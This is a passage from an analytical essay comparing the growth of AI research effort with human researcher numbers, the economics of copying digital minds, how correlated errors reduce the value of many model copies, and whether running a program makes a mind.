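A growing population of AI workers would matter most if it sped up research. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI research effort has been growing about 25x a year, while the number of human researchers grows about 4% a year, and conclude that AI effort is growing more than 500 times as fast. The 25x combines growth in computing for training and running models with growth in algorithmic efficiency. If computing capacity accounts for 2.5x, the other factors must account for the remaining 10x.

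The ratio of 500 compares percentage growth rates. Comparing doubling times for the same growth gives a smaller ratio of about 80, since AI effort doubles every 2.6 months and the number of researchers every 17.7 years.

The comparison also favours AI because it includes improvements in AI's programs and computing power but only the number of human researchers, who get better software and faster computers every year too. Even if each researcher became 20% more productive every year, a generous assumption, human research effort would grow 25% a year and AI effort would still double about 15 times as fast.

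With growth this fast, AI and people would do roughly equal amounts of research only briefly. If AI did a thousandth as much research as people, at 25x a year it would catch up in just over two years, and a year later it would be doing 24 times as much. With growth in chips alone, at 2.5x a year, catching up would take about eight years. The timing therefore depends less on chip production than on whether efficiency can keep improving tenfold a year.

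It also depends on AI being able to do the whole job. If models can write code and analyse data but cannot decide which experiments are worth running, adding more models will leave more of these decisions waiting for human researchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse focus mainly on the period after AI matches people at research, when more AI effort would add directly to total research effort. Before then, the growth rate of AI effort partly measures growth in work that wasn't limiting research progress.

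### Copies

Raising a person takes about twenty years, whereas copying a program takes as long as moving its files. If the number of digital minds doubled every hour, one mind would become 66 million in about 26 hours. The copies would then occupy all the chips in the worked example, and making more would require new hardware or more efficient programs.

Robin Hanson develops this idea in *The Age of Em* (2016), which describes an economy run by computer emulations of human brains. Once anyone can copy a skilled worker, competition among copies pushes wages down towards the cost of running the hardware. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom similarly argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021) that digital minds could multiply as fast as hardware allowed. In the long run, their numbers would therefore grow as fast as the economy could make hardware for them, whereas human numbers depend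 on the birth rate.

This is why chip production is the right quantity to compare with human population growth, if digital minds ever become possible. But chip production only sets the maximum number of minds, and owners may run far fewer. They will add a copy only if it earns more than the same chips would in another use. The number of people to befriend would limit Shiller's virtual friends long before the supply of chips did. Demand for Hanson's workers would be harder to exhaust, because falling wages make more jobs worth doing.

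Copies of one model may also be worth less than the same number of people, because they tend to make the same mistakes. The standard formula for averaging correlated judgments shows how large this effect can be. If n copies answer the same question and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, they are worth

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent judgments. With a correlation of 0.1, a million copies are worth only about ten. The same problem weakens Kremer's argument that twice as many people have twice as many ideas, which requires them not to keep having the same ones.

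The loss is much smaller when copies work on different tasks. A million copies that each repair a different program do a million repairs, even if all of them would fail on the same hard case. Denain and colleagues also note that copies have an advantage over people, because if they learn from their work, they can share what they learn with one another. A count of minds is thus a reasonable measure of how much separate work the copies could do, but not of how many different opinions they would give.

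### Whether running a program makes a mind

Matching a brain's computing capacity does not guarantee a mind. Somebody has to write or train the right program, and some philosophers doubt that any program could have experiences. Their doubt hardly matters for counting labour, because a system that does an accountant's job does it whether or not it feels anything. But if they are right, the number of programs whose interests deserve consideration could be zero, however much computing capacity grows.

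Shiller avoids the question by counting systems that look like minds. He thinks current AI systems would deserve moral consideration only if most mainstream theories are wrong or the systems satisfy those theories in some non-obvious way. He also grades how strongly each kind of system shows the five traits. Virtual friends score 0.87 out of 1, virtual researchers 0.36 and robot labourers 0.22. The systems that could become most numerous for economic reasons are therefore among those that look least like minds. Companies may prefer to keep them that way so that their products don't look like slaves.
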